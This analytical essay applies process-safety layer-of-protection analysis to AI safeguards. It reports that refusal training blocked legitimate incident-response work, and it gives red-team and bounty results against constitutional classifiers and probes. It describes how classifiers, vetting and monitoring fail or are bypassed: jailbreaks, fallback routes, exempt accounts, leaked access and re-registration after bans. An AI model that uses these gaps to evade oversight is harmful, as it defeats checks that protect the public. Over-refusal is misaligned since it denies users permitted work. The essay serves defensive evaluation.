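Refusal training can also block legitimate work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. During a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that July, the company's main hosted model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. Fable 5.1's low rates of needless refusal suggest that the trade-off is improving,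 at least on Anthropic's test set, but that set may not contain the requests a defender makes during an incident.

Suppose a casual user asks once and rewords the request three times. At Fable 5.1's rates, if the four attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets harmful help is 20 per cent through the API, which gives a credit of 5, and 1.9 per cent on claude.ai, which gives a credit of 54. Both credits are probably a little low, because four wordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together. A defensible credit is 5 for a product without a well-tested system prompt and 10 for a product with one, because the credit for ordinary control systems is capped at 10.

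More test results of the same kind wouldn't raise the cap of 10, because the cap reflects the risk of unexamined changes. To raise it, a developer would have to show that every new version and system prompt passes the same tests before going into service. The developer would also need failure rates from a random sample of real harmful requests, and data on what people do after a refusal.

Refusal alone gets a credit of 1 against a persistent individual. If each conversation has the 16 per cent failure rate that Anthropic measured for child safety through the API, ten independent conversations give an 83 per cent chance of at least one failure, and a persistent individual has weeks to keep trying. A system prompt helps, as the claude.ai results show, but Anthropic's simulated users followed a script for a few turns and then stopped. Talos found that people got past refusals without any special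 technique.

This credit could rise if developers tested the bare model in whole campaigns, with the classifiers switched off and testers who match the actor in skill and patience. By the usual 95 per cent bound, five independent campaigns without a success would support a credit of 2, and 29 would support a credit of 10. Each campaign would take weeks, and developers would have to repeat the set for each new version unless they could show that its refusals had not changed. Testers already spend longer than that in total attacking hosted models, but mostly with every safeguard running, so most of that testing does not measure how well refusal training works alone.

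Refusal training also gets a credit of 1 against an organised group, and better evidence is less likely to change that. The group can pay for expert time and automated attacks, and it can divide a task among several models. Test campaigns by a team with similar resources could justify a higher credit if they found no way past the refusals, but only on the hosted route.

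## Input and output classifiers as protection layers

A safety classifier resembles a trip more than refusal training does, because it has its own parts. It scores a text for harmfulness, and the system stops the exchange when the score crosses a threshold. The score corresponds to the trip's sensor, the threshold to the set point, and the code that cuts off the answer to the valve. A developer can test these parts separately from the main model and replace them without retraining it.

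### What each design reads

| Design | What it reads | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The prompt | Before the main model answers |
| Output classifier | The answer, as the model writes it | During the answer |
| Exchange classifier | The prompt, then the answer alongside it | Before and during the answer |
| Probe | The main model's internal activity | During the answer |

An input classifier has to predict what the answer will contain from the prompt alone. An output classifier receives the answer as tokens, which are words or parts of words, but doesn't receive the question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an output classifier built at Anthropic that estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer the first time this estimate exceeds a threshold.

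An answer can look harmless without the question. After finding that attackers exploited this weakness, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It checks the prompt first, then checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the prompt.

A probe is much simpler. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

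harm score at token t = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the activations. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

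Training a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to score every token. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may open with the same paragraph, and ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues give most of the weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely harmful, so the shared opening has little effect. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, which keeps one odd word from triggering a block.

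In Anthropic's production design, the probe watches all traffic and passes the suspicious part, about 5.5 per cent, to an exchange classifier. The final score gives the probe 55 per cent of the weight and the classifier 45 per cent. OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier has the easier task of detecting whether the text concerns a sensitive topic such as biology.

The arrangement of the classifiers determines whether an analyst multiplies their PFDs or adds them. A harmful exchange has to get past both an input and an output classifier, so if each misses 5 per cent independently, 0.25 per cent gets through. In a cascade, the second stage receives only what the first stage escalates. If the first misses 1 per cent and the second misses 5 per cent of the rest, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6 per cent. The two stages therefore count as one layer, as do a relief valve and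 the isolating valve in front of it.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are named for the list of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate their training data. Anthropic calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document of that name that guides the main model. The list permits explanations of school chemistry, for example, but forbids content on acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers in every category. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases them, applies known jailbreaks, and adds model-generated attacks and harmless text from contractors. When a threat changes, the company can edit the list and generate new data.

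Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it, of whom about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for a commercial product.

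To find out how much each safeguard contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different configurations.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal training, no classifiers | 16% | |
| Refusal training | 14% | 1.1 |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 7 |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 4 |

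Each row includes the safeguards in the rows above it, so an analyst can multiply the reductions without assuming that the safeguards fail independently. The two classifiers together stopped 27 of every 28 attacks that got past refusal training. But these rates are for single attempts. Also, the unprotected model gave harmful help in only 16 per cent of cases, probably because participants had reworded many questions until the answers were no longer harmful.

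Sharma and colleagues then built a second version that was meant to be practical to deploy. They based it on a smaller model, limited it to chemical weapons and trained it on a longer list of permitted content. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks, including kinds absent from its training data, from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent, a factor of at least 17. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing cost. The 4,720 hours of human attacks tested only the earlier prototype, which was impractical to deploy.

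Sharma and colleagues also sketch how partial protection would affect a long project. Their best participant got detailed answers to at most six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent, which corresponds to a credit of about 165. But success depended on the question. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so someone who needed only the easy ones would do much better than the formula predicts.

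### Cheaper classifiers, fewer breaches

By January 2026 Anthropic had cut the compute its classifiers needed to a small fraction of the earlier amount. Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of the classifiers using the same kind of paid testing, now with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk breach if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

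| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Breaches on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The later system clearly uses less compute, but the evidence that it has fewer breaches is weaker. At the first system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk breaches on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The main models behind the classifiers also differed, and the bounty rules changed along the way.

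The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but expert testers outside the programme found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. Results from a bounty open to a few hundred people are evidently a poor guide to what a smaller number of specialists can do.

An analyst has to count the whole search for a breach, not each attempt within it, so one breach in 198,000 attempts does not justify a credit of nearly 200,000. The last system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing with no breach that worked on all eight questions. By the 3/n rule, applied to hours, the data are consistent with up to one such breach per 580 hours. If a breach is equally likely in any hour, someone who keeps trying for 40 hours has up to a 7 per cent chance of success, which gives a credit of 15. Over 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, the chance is up to 50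 per cent and the credit is 2. Counting the single high-risk breach as a defeat lowers these credits to about 10 and 1.5.

### Why false alarms lower the credit

Very few of the requests that reach a hosted model come from someone planning serious harm, so most of what a classifier blocks is harmless. The share of blocks that are correct is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f),

where π is the fraction of requests that are harmful, c is the fraction of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate, the fraction of harmless requests that it blocks.

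Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and that the classifier's scores for harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width, with the harmful curve centered at a higher score. Raising the threshold then flags fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones. The numbers below are invented, except for the first two false-positive rates, which match the refusal rates Anthropic reported in 2025 and 2026.

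| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Harmful requests missed | Credit per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 85 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% | 5% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% | 11% | 9 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 43% | 25% | 4 |

Even in the last row, most blocks are mistakes. Customers complain about mistaken blocks but not about missed harmful requests, so commercial pressure always pushes towards the bottom of the table. A better classifier moves the two curves apart and improves every row, which is how Anthropic could cut refusals without an obvious loss of protection.

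Developers usually set the false-positive rate first and accept whatever PFD results. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the refusal rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points on one set of ordinary conversations and 5 points on a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. In functional safety, an engineer first derives the PFD from the tolerable frequency of the accident and then works out what is needed to achieve it.

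Claude Fable 5 came closer to following the engineer's order. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the company judged that the model could significantly help a malicious person. To make false alarms more bearable, it passed blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and retraining had reduced these fallbacks by about 85 per cent. The company checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, meaning those with both good and bad applications, but it gave no miss rate, so an analyst can't tell whether the PFD stayed the same.

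Some reductions in false alarms come from a change in what counts as harmful. Anthropic reports that the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 block 60 per cent fewer harmless requests than before, partly because customers may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. If an attacker needs help only with finding a vulnerability, the new rule removes this layer of protection.

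### Separate model or shared model

Under the specificity test, classifiers earn credit only for the few subjects they cover. Anthropic's published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Fable 5 adds cyber attacks. None of these classifiers screens for covert influence campaigns, so their credit in that scenario is 1. If the constitution used to train the classifiers omits a route to a weapon, the input classifier, the output classifier and the probe will probably all miss it, and testing them against the same constitution will not reveal the gap.

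In principle, a separate classifier is more independent of the main model than a probe is, because it has its own weights. The probe takes its readings from the model that writes the answer, much as the Buncefield alarms took theirs from the stuck gauge. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers.

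All three learned from the same kind of synthetic data, so the difference presumably comes from what they read. Two models that read the same text may be fooled by the same wording, while the probe reads the main model's internal representation of the text. This supports using a probe beside a separate classifier, but the test used a fixed set of exchanges, and nobody was trying to fool the probe. The test also doesn't show how often the probe fails together with the main model's own refusals, which an analyst needs to know before crediting both.

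### What the layer's boundary takes in

A classifier that scores every text correctly can still fail as a protection layer if the system acts on its flags too late. In the prototype test, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the surrounding code, which released up to 128 tokens, perhaps a hundred words, after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A similar but milder problem affects the published success rates. In tests on fixed exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, which they concede may understate how many attacks succeed.

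A block may also not end the scenario. When a classifier stopped a request to Fable 5 in the web or mobile app, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8. In the API, the request failed unless the customer had set up a fallback, and the reply included the category of the block, according to Anthropic. The classifier's credit therefore applies only to help that Fable 5 can give and the weaker Opus 4.8 can't. For anything Opus 4.8 can do, the relevant safeguards are those on Opus 4.8. Naming the category helps honest developers but also gives attackers some of the feedback that red-teamers get.

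Some users' requests never pass through the classifiers. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners, and it exempts some other customers through access controls. For its biology trials, it gave outside experts a version without refusal training. An auditor also has to find out whether the main model keeps answering when the classifier service goes down. If it does, every request gets through, whereas a system that stops answering loses business but stays safe.

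Suppose a classifier misses 5 per cent of campaigns, the filter is down and letting requests through 0.1 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of campaigns run through an exempted account. The combined PFD is about 0.061, which gives a credit of about 16, instead of the 20 implied by the miss rate alone. The 1 per cent could be much higher for an organised group, since it would look for an exempted account.

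### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over its safeguards three days after launch. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Then the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

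Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the bypass was dangerous. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic says it deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique got into this margin without reaching anything that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic is defending its own product here, but its argument fits the logic of LOPA, in which a layer fails only if the scenario can proceed to its consequence, although a plant would still record the event as a near miss.

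Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but flags more harmless coding requests than the old one. The 99 per cent figure covers only one known technique, which the classifier was built to block, so it can't serve as the layer's PFD. Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, but an analyst can't get a failure rate from that assessment either.

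The episode showed that there is no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Two of its four criteria concern what the attacker gains, which depends on how far the help goes beyond existing tools and how many different tasks it covers. These determine whether a breach defeats the layer in a given scenario. The other two are how much skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily others can find the jailbreak. They indicate which types of actor can use it. With scores on all four, an analyst could at least decide which breaches to count.

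### A proof that no filter is complete

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out the proof, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a version of it in May (Vassilev, 2026). The proof adapts the incompleteness theorem of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

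The proof starts from the set of prompts that a policy forbids. This set is infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to the longest forbidden prompt would give a longer one. For a large number n, only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. So the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n" is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts x.

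Suppose the guardrails could prove it for one of them. Then someone could write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all proofs and outputs the first x with a valid proof. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down (20 bits for n = 1,000,000). For large n the program is far shorter than n. But it outputs x, so the statement about x was false, which is a contradiction. The guardrails therefore can't prove the statement for any x, although it is true of infinitely many.

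Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this step is weaker than the ones before it. The unprovable statements concern the length of programs, and a classifier doesn't have to prove anything about program length to block a prompt. A finite filter could stop every adversarial prompt by blocking all prompts, though it would be useless. The practical conclusion is that a filter that must let legitimate requests through will miss some harmful ones, and the red-team record supports this more directly than the theorem does. Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, whose prompts have a maximum length, and adds that nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits.

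Even if the theorem held in full, it would show only that a classifier's PFD is above zero, which LOPA already assumes for every valve and trip. It would not help determine how much credit the classifier deserves, because it gives no rate at which attackers find the prompts that work. Vassilev points out that it also gives them no method for finding those prompts. The practical advice that follows is to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the filters and plan for recovery. NIST describes the aim as making a new exploit cost more than attackers can spend. On that view, a filter that stops nearly every attack by one person may not protect against a state at all.

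The word "guardrail" obscures that difference. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) questions whether the idea of a guardrail is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways of controlling risk. Highway engineers rate a crash barrier by the weight, speed and angle of the vehicle it must hold, so a designer knows not to use a barrier meant for cars where it must stop lorries. A claim that a classifier blocks 95 per cent of jailbreaks lacks an equivalent rating, which would specify the attacker's skill, tools and time, and the subjects on which the figure holds.

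### The credit against each type of actor

The two published comparisons with and without classifiers give reduction factors of at least 17 and about 28 against a casual user, beyond what refusal training achieves. HSE's cap for instrumented protection outside the standard applies because developers retrain classifiers often and without equivalent discipline. The defensible credit is 10 for a hosted model if the classifiers cover the subject and the developer has made the same comparison for that subject on the system in use. Otherwise it is 1.

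Anthropic's probe-and-classifier system and refusal training together have a risk reduction factor of 2 against a persistent individual who spends 400 hours searching for a jailbreak. They share one factor because testers attacked both together. Paid testers are probably more skilled than most people working alone, which makes the factor cautious, but it doesn't cover someone who uses a published jailbreak. To claim a factor of 10 over 400 hours, a developer would need about 11,400 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, repeated after any change that could weaken the filter. The thousands of hours spent testing Fable 5 before launch might also support a factor of 2, but an analyst can't calculate it without an exact total for each subject.

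An organised group can hire the kind of specialists who broke the two-stage cascade, so the credit is 1. The group may not even need to attack the filter. Anthropic judges that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's weights.

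## Access controls, identity checks and usage policies as protection layers

Refusal training and classifiers work on the text of a request, while terms of use, account requirements, identity checks and bans for misuse apply to the person making it. Lists of safeguards often group these latter measures as access controls, but not all of them can detect a danger, decide what to do and act in time, as a protection layer must.

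| Measure | Detect | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Nothing | Sets the rule that others apply | Nothing |
| Account and payment | Missing or invalid login or card | Automatic | Refuse service |
| Verified identity or vetted status | False or insufficient credentials | Automatic check or human reviewer | Keep the ordinary safeguards in place |
| Monitoring and bans | Harmful patterns across an account's requests | Investigators | Close the account |

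A usage policy states what customers may not do. For example, customers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals looser safeguards, may not use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or election interference. A document can't detect or stop a breach, so, like a plant's written procedures, it counts only within a layer that enforces it. Its content still matters because developers train refusals, build classifiers and ban accounts according to the same rules, so all three let through anything dangerous that the rules permit.

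An account requirement stops only people who can't or won't open an account. An ordinary account also reveals little about its owner, which is why the June export controls on Claude Fable 5 forced Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Accounts are useful mainly because the developer can close them. Monitoring detects misuse and closing the account stops it, so an analyst should count the two as one layer, like a sensor and the valve it triggers.

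### Vetted access to looser safeguards

Identity checks matter because some requests look the same whether an attacker or a defender sends them. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a tester may need the same exploit as a criminal. Anthropic explains that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It planned to block this kind of work on Fable 5 until it had better controls to limit access to "known good actors".

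Anthropic still releases one model with two sets of safeguards, now as Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8 on most products, as Fable 5 did, so Anthropic concludes that the public version gives no more help with cyber attacks than Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's defences, but it gives an idea of the capability that vetting restricts.

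OpenAI began its release of GPT-6 Astra in September with a small group of "alpha testers" who had access to the model's full cyber abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's existing program for trusted security customers. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't check whom it admitted. It planned to widen access through Daybreak, its program for vetted security work.

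These are the tiers that the two companies describe:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and perhaps a live selfie; registration details for an organisation | Two days | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Testing credentials or proof of a security program | Two weeks | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development |
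| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | None | Tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, verified identity, a paid plan and a physical security key | Not given | Fewer refusals on several models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Not given | Specialised cyber models; fewer refusals on Astra |

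The companies differ most in what they offer to individuals. OpenAI keeps Astra's standard safeguards for Daybreak Blue users, though it is working to relax them. Anthropic has widened access faster. In June it offered Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its program for cyber defenders and providers of critical software. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at its launch in September. Since 6 October, independent researchers with a paid plan have been able to apply for Mythos 5.1 and expect an answer in about two days, although only the higher tiers allow exploit development.

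Approval can be faster still. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked some security work in the morning and the Cyber Verification Program approved the researcher that afternoon. The program then had a single level of access. A quick decision can still be careful, since software can check a passport in minutes, but it leaves little time to find out what the applicant intends to do.

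### What the evidence establishes

A photo ID and a selfie show that the applicant is the person on the document, but not that the person is honest. A persistent attacker with a clean record can apply under their own name and pass an identity check that is working as designed. The check may still deter some people, because police can trace a verified user, but nobody can calculate a PFD for this effect without knowing how many people it deters.

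Applicants for Red Team Access provide stronger evidence. Anthropic accepts accreditation from testing bodies, credits for publicly reported vulnerabilities and, from smaller firms, client references. It prefers sources that it can check independently. Most of this evidence shows that a firm exists and is good at breaking into systems, which may be equally true of an organised malicious group.

Applicants for this tier must also attest that they run background checks on staff and use devices that the organisation controls. An attestation is weaker evidence than a test. A plant that credits a trip as a protection layer needs the record of its last proof test, and the maintenance department's assurance that it does the tests is not enough.

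Some controls guard against stolen accounts rather than false applicants. Daybreak requires individuals to have a physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough. Anthropic requires organisations in its program to replace API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days. If thefts are spread evenly across the week, a stolen API key works for three and a half days on average and at most seven. Replacing keys could interrupt a two-month campaign, unless the thief can also steal the next key, but it does little against an attack that takes a day.

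Document checks are less effective against resale. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell their access or pass it on to customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm offers with the model, and doesn't yet approve products in which the firm's customers can write their own prompts. Enforcing both restrictions requires monitoring that can distinguish a firm's employees from other people using its account.

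### Failures so far

Vetted access failed almost immediately in its best-known case. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it to about 40 companies because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, cites a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private online chat gained access on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems.

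The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, but the layer still failed because people Anthropic had not approved had access to abilities it meant to withhold. A stricter identity check would probably not have helped, because the contractor was presumably who they claimed to be.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If each approved organisation hypothetically had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18 per cent with 40 organisations and 87 per cent with 400.

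People can also obtain false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean scheme to obtain jobs by fraud and a service that used AI to supply synthetic identities. Neither case shows that anyone deceived an AI developer's own checks. But approved organisations choose which of their employees get access, so a fraudulent employee at an approved firm could get the access granted to that firm.

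Developers publish counts of the bans that result from monitoring. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to study. OpenAI (2025) had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Neither figure gives a PFD, because that also requires the number of accounts that nobody caught. If 1,000 accounts had misused Claude for malicious cyber activity and Anthropic had banned 832 of them in time, the PFD would be 0.17 and the credit 6. With 10,000 such accounts and the same 832 bans, the credit would be 1.1.

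The published cases aren't a random sample either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that these "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) adds that only one of them, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos models. That is mildly encouraging about the newest safeguards, but it could also be because the people misusing those models were better at avoiding detection, or because few people had misused them yet.

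Providers discover some cases only with outside help. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodia-based scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, as it explains in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). An analyst can reasonably include such tips in the layer, but they tend to arrive after the scammers have started contacting victims.

People also return after being banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages of their work. In that case, a ban by one developer removes only one of several tools.

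### One failure, two layers

Identity checks don't depend on the prompt, so wording that gets past the main model and its classifiers has no effect on them. They also establish who is asking, which no classifier can get from the text. Judged only by shared causes of failure, they should be among the most independent safeguards a developer has.

Developers use vetting mainly to decide whom to exempt from other safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), which covers protections against biological weapons, describes an arrangement under which vetted customers can be exempted from certain classifier actions. Anthropic keeps monitoring these customers and may switch the classifiers back on. If the wrong person gets hold of an exempt account, the identity check has failed and at least part of the classifier layer is already off. An analyst who multiplies the two PFDs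 therefore underestimates the risk by treating the failures as independent.

The correct analysis has two routes to the same harm. Let q be the chance that an attacker obtains an exempted account and c the PFD of the ordinary safeguards. If the exempted account offers no protection at all, the combined PFD is

q + (1 − q)c.

With q at 0.02 and c at 0.01, this is about 0.03, a credit of 34. Making the ordinary safeguards ten times better raises the credit only to 48, and perfect ones would give 50, because the quality of the vetting limits what any classifier can achieve.

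This is pessimistic because exemptions are partial. Anthropic's cyber program leaves the biological safeguards in place, and classifiers still block some cyber requests in every tier. If an exemption is limited to one subject, a stolen account weakens the safeguards for only one set of scenarios.

Monitoring is then the main safeguard left on an exempted account, and it can be weaker there too. Anthropic requires data retention for the cyber program, but organisations that already have an exemption from data storage can take part without it for internal work. The program isn't generally available on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to models, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. That is a good reason to exclude it, but the same model can therefore have different layers depending on which company's servers a customer uses.

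On ordinary accounts, monitoring has more in common with the real-time classifiers than identity checks do. Anthropic reviews traffic afterwards with more powerful classifiers. With more computing power and no user waiting, these can catch jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers missed. But if both follow the same definition of harm, both will miss whatever the definition omits. Anthropic says it also updates its real-time detection with what it learns from banned accounts, which improves the safeguards but may make their blind spots more alike.

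### When a ban comes too late

Monitoring after the fact can't prevent the first harmful answer. Anthropic acknowledges that its offline systems don't let it intervene immediately in a specific case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how, after a detection, investigators review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts. Such monitoring is more like a plant's periodic inspection than an automatic trip, so its value depends on how long the harm takes to develop.

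If a ban comes after 20 days of harmful activity on average, and is equally likely on each day until it happens, a campaign that needs L days finishes before the ban with probability e^(−L/20).

| Length of campaign | Chance of finishing before a ban | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 1.05 |
| 7 days | 70% | 1.4 |
| 20 days | 37% | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 5% | 20 |

Cyber attacks can fall at the top of this table. One test Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1 gives a model two or six hours to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. In 2025 Anthropic reported on a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware. A ban could hinder further development but could not recall the copies already sold.

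Biological weapons fall nearer the bottom, at least according to the developers. Experts Anthropic consulted stressed that most of the danger lies in help with long processes that require repeated interactions. An investigator can also review weeks of requests and see a purpose that no single request reveals. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose users asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that disclosed the operation's security concerns.

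The 5 per cent in the table assumes that a ban ends the campaign. A ban closes the account but doesn't take back the answers the person has already received. If the person can open another account in three days and continue, three bans on average interrupt a campaign of 60 active days, which then takes 69 days. The credit then falls from 20 to almost 1, except against people who give up. Monitoring therefore gives much more protection when a verified identity ties each account to one person. The programs described here verify only people who want fewer restrictions.

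The length of time that traffic is stored also limits detection. In June, Anthropic began storing all traffic to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days and deleting it afterwards in almost all cases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the data help the company find attacks spread over many requests. If a campaign goes unnoticed for three months, roughly the first two months of requests will be gone when somebody looks.

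### Privacy, exclusion and the open alternative

Almost everyone burdened by these measures is innocent. Applicants hand over identity documents, and Fable customers' traffic stays on file for a month so that investigators can find a few dangerous people. Anthropic says it won't train models on the stored data, that it logs all human access, and that it will let eligible organisations keep the data on cloud servers they control. These protections reduce the harm from storage but don't remove it, and customers have to take most of them on trust. But an account without stored traffic or some substitute for it should get no credit for monitoring after the fact.

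Vetting also shuts out some cybersecurity professionals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode welcomed Anthropic's program but told SecurityBrief that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers at either OpenAI or Anthropic.

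The companies have responded by adding tiers and speeding up decisions, and a rejected applicant to Anthropic's program may try again after seven days. Honest applicants need these concessions, but they also help dishonest ones. If a false application had a 2 per cent chance of approval and weekly attempts were independent, the chance of at least one approval in a year would be 65 per cent. Reviewers would lower this figure by keeping track of earlier rejections, so the record of past applications should count as part of the layer.

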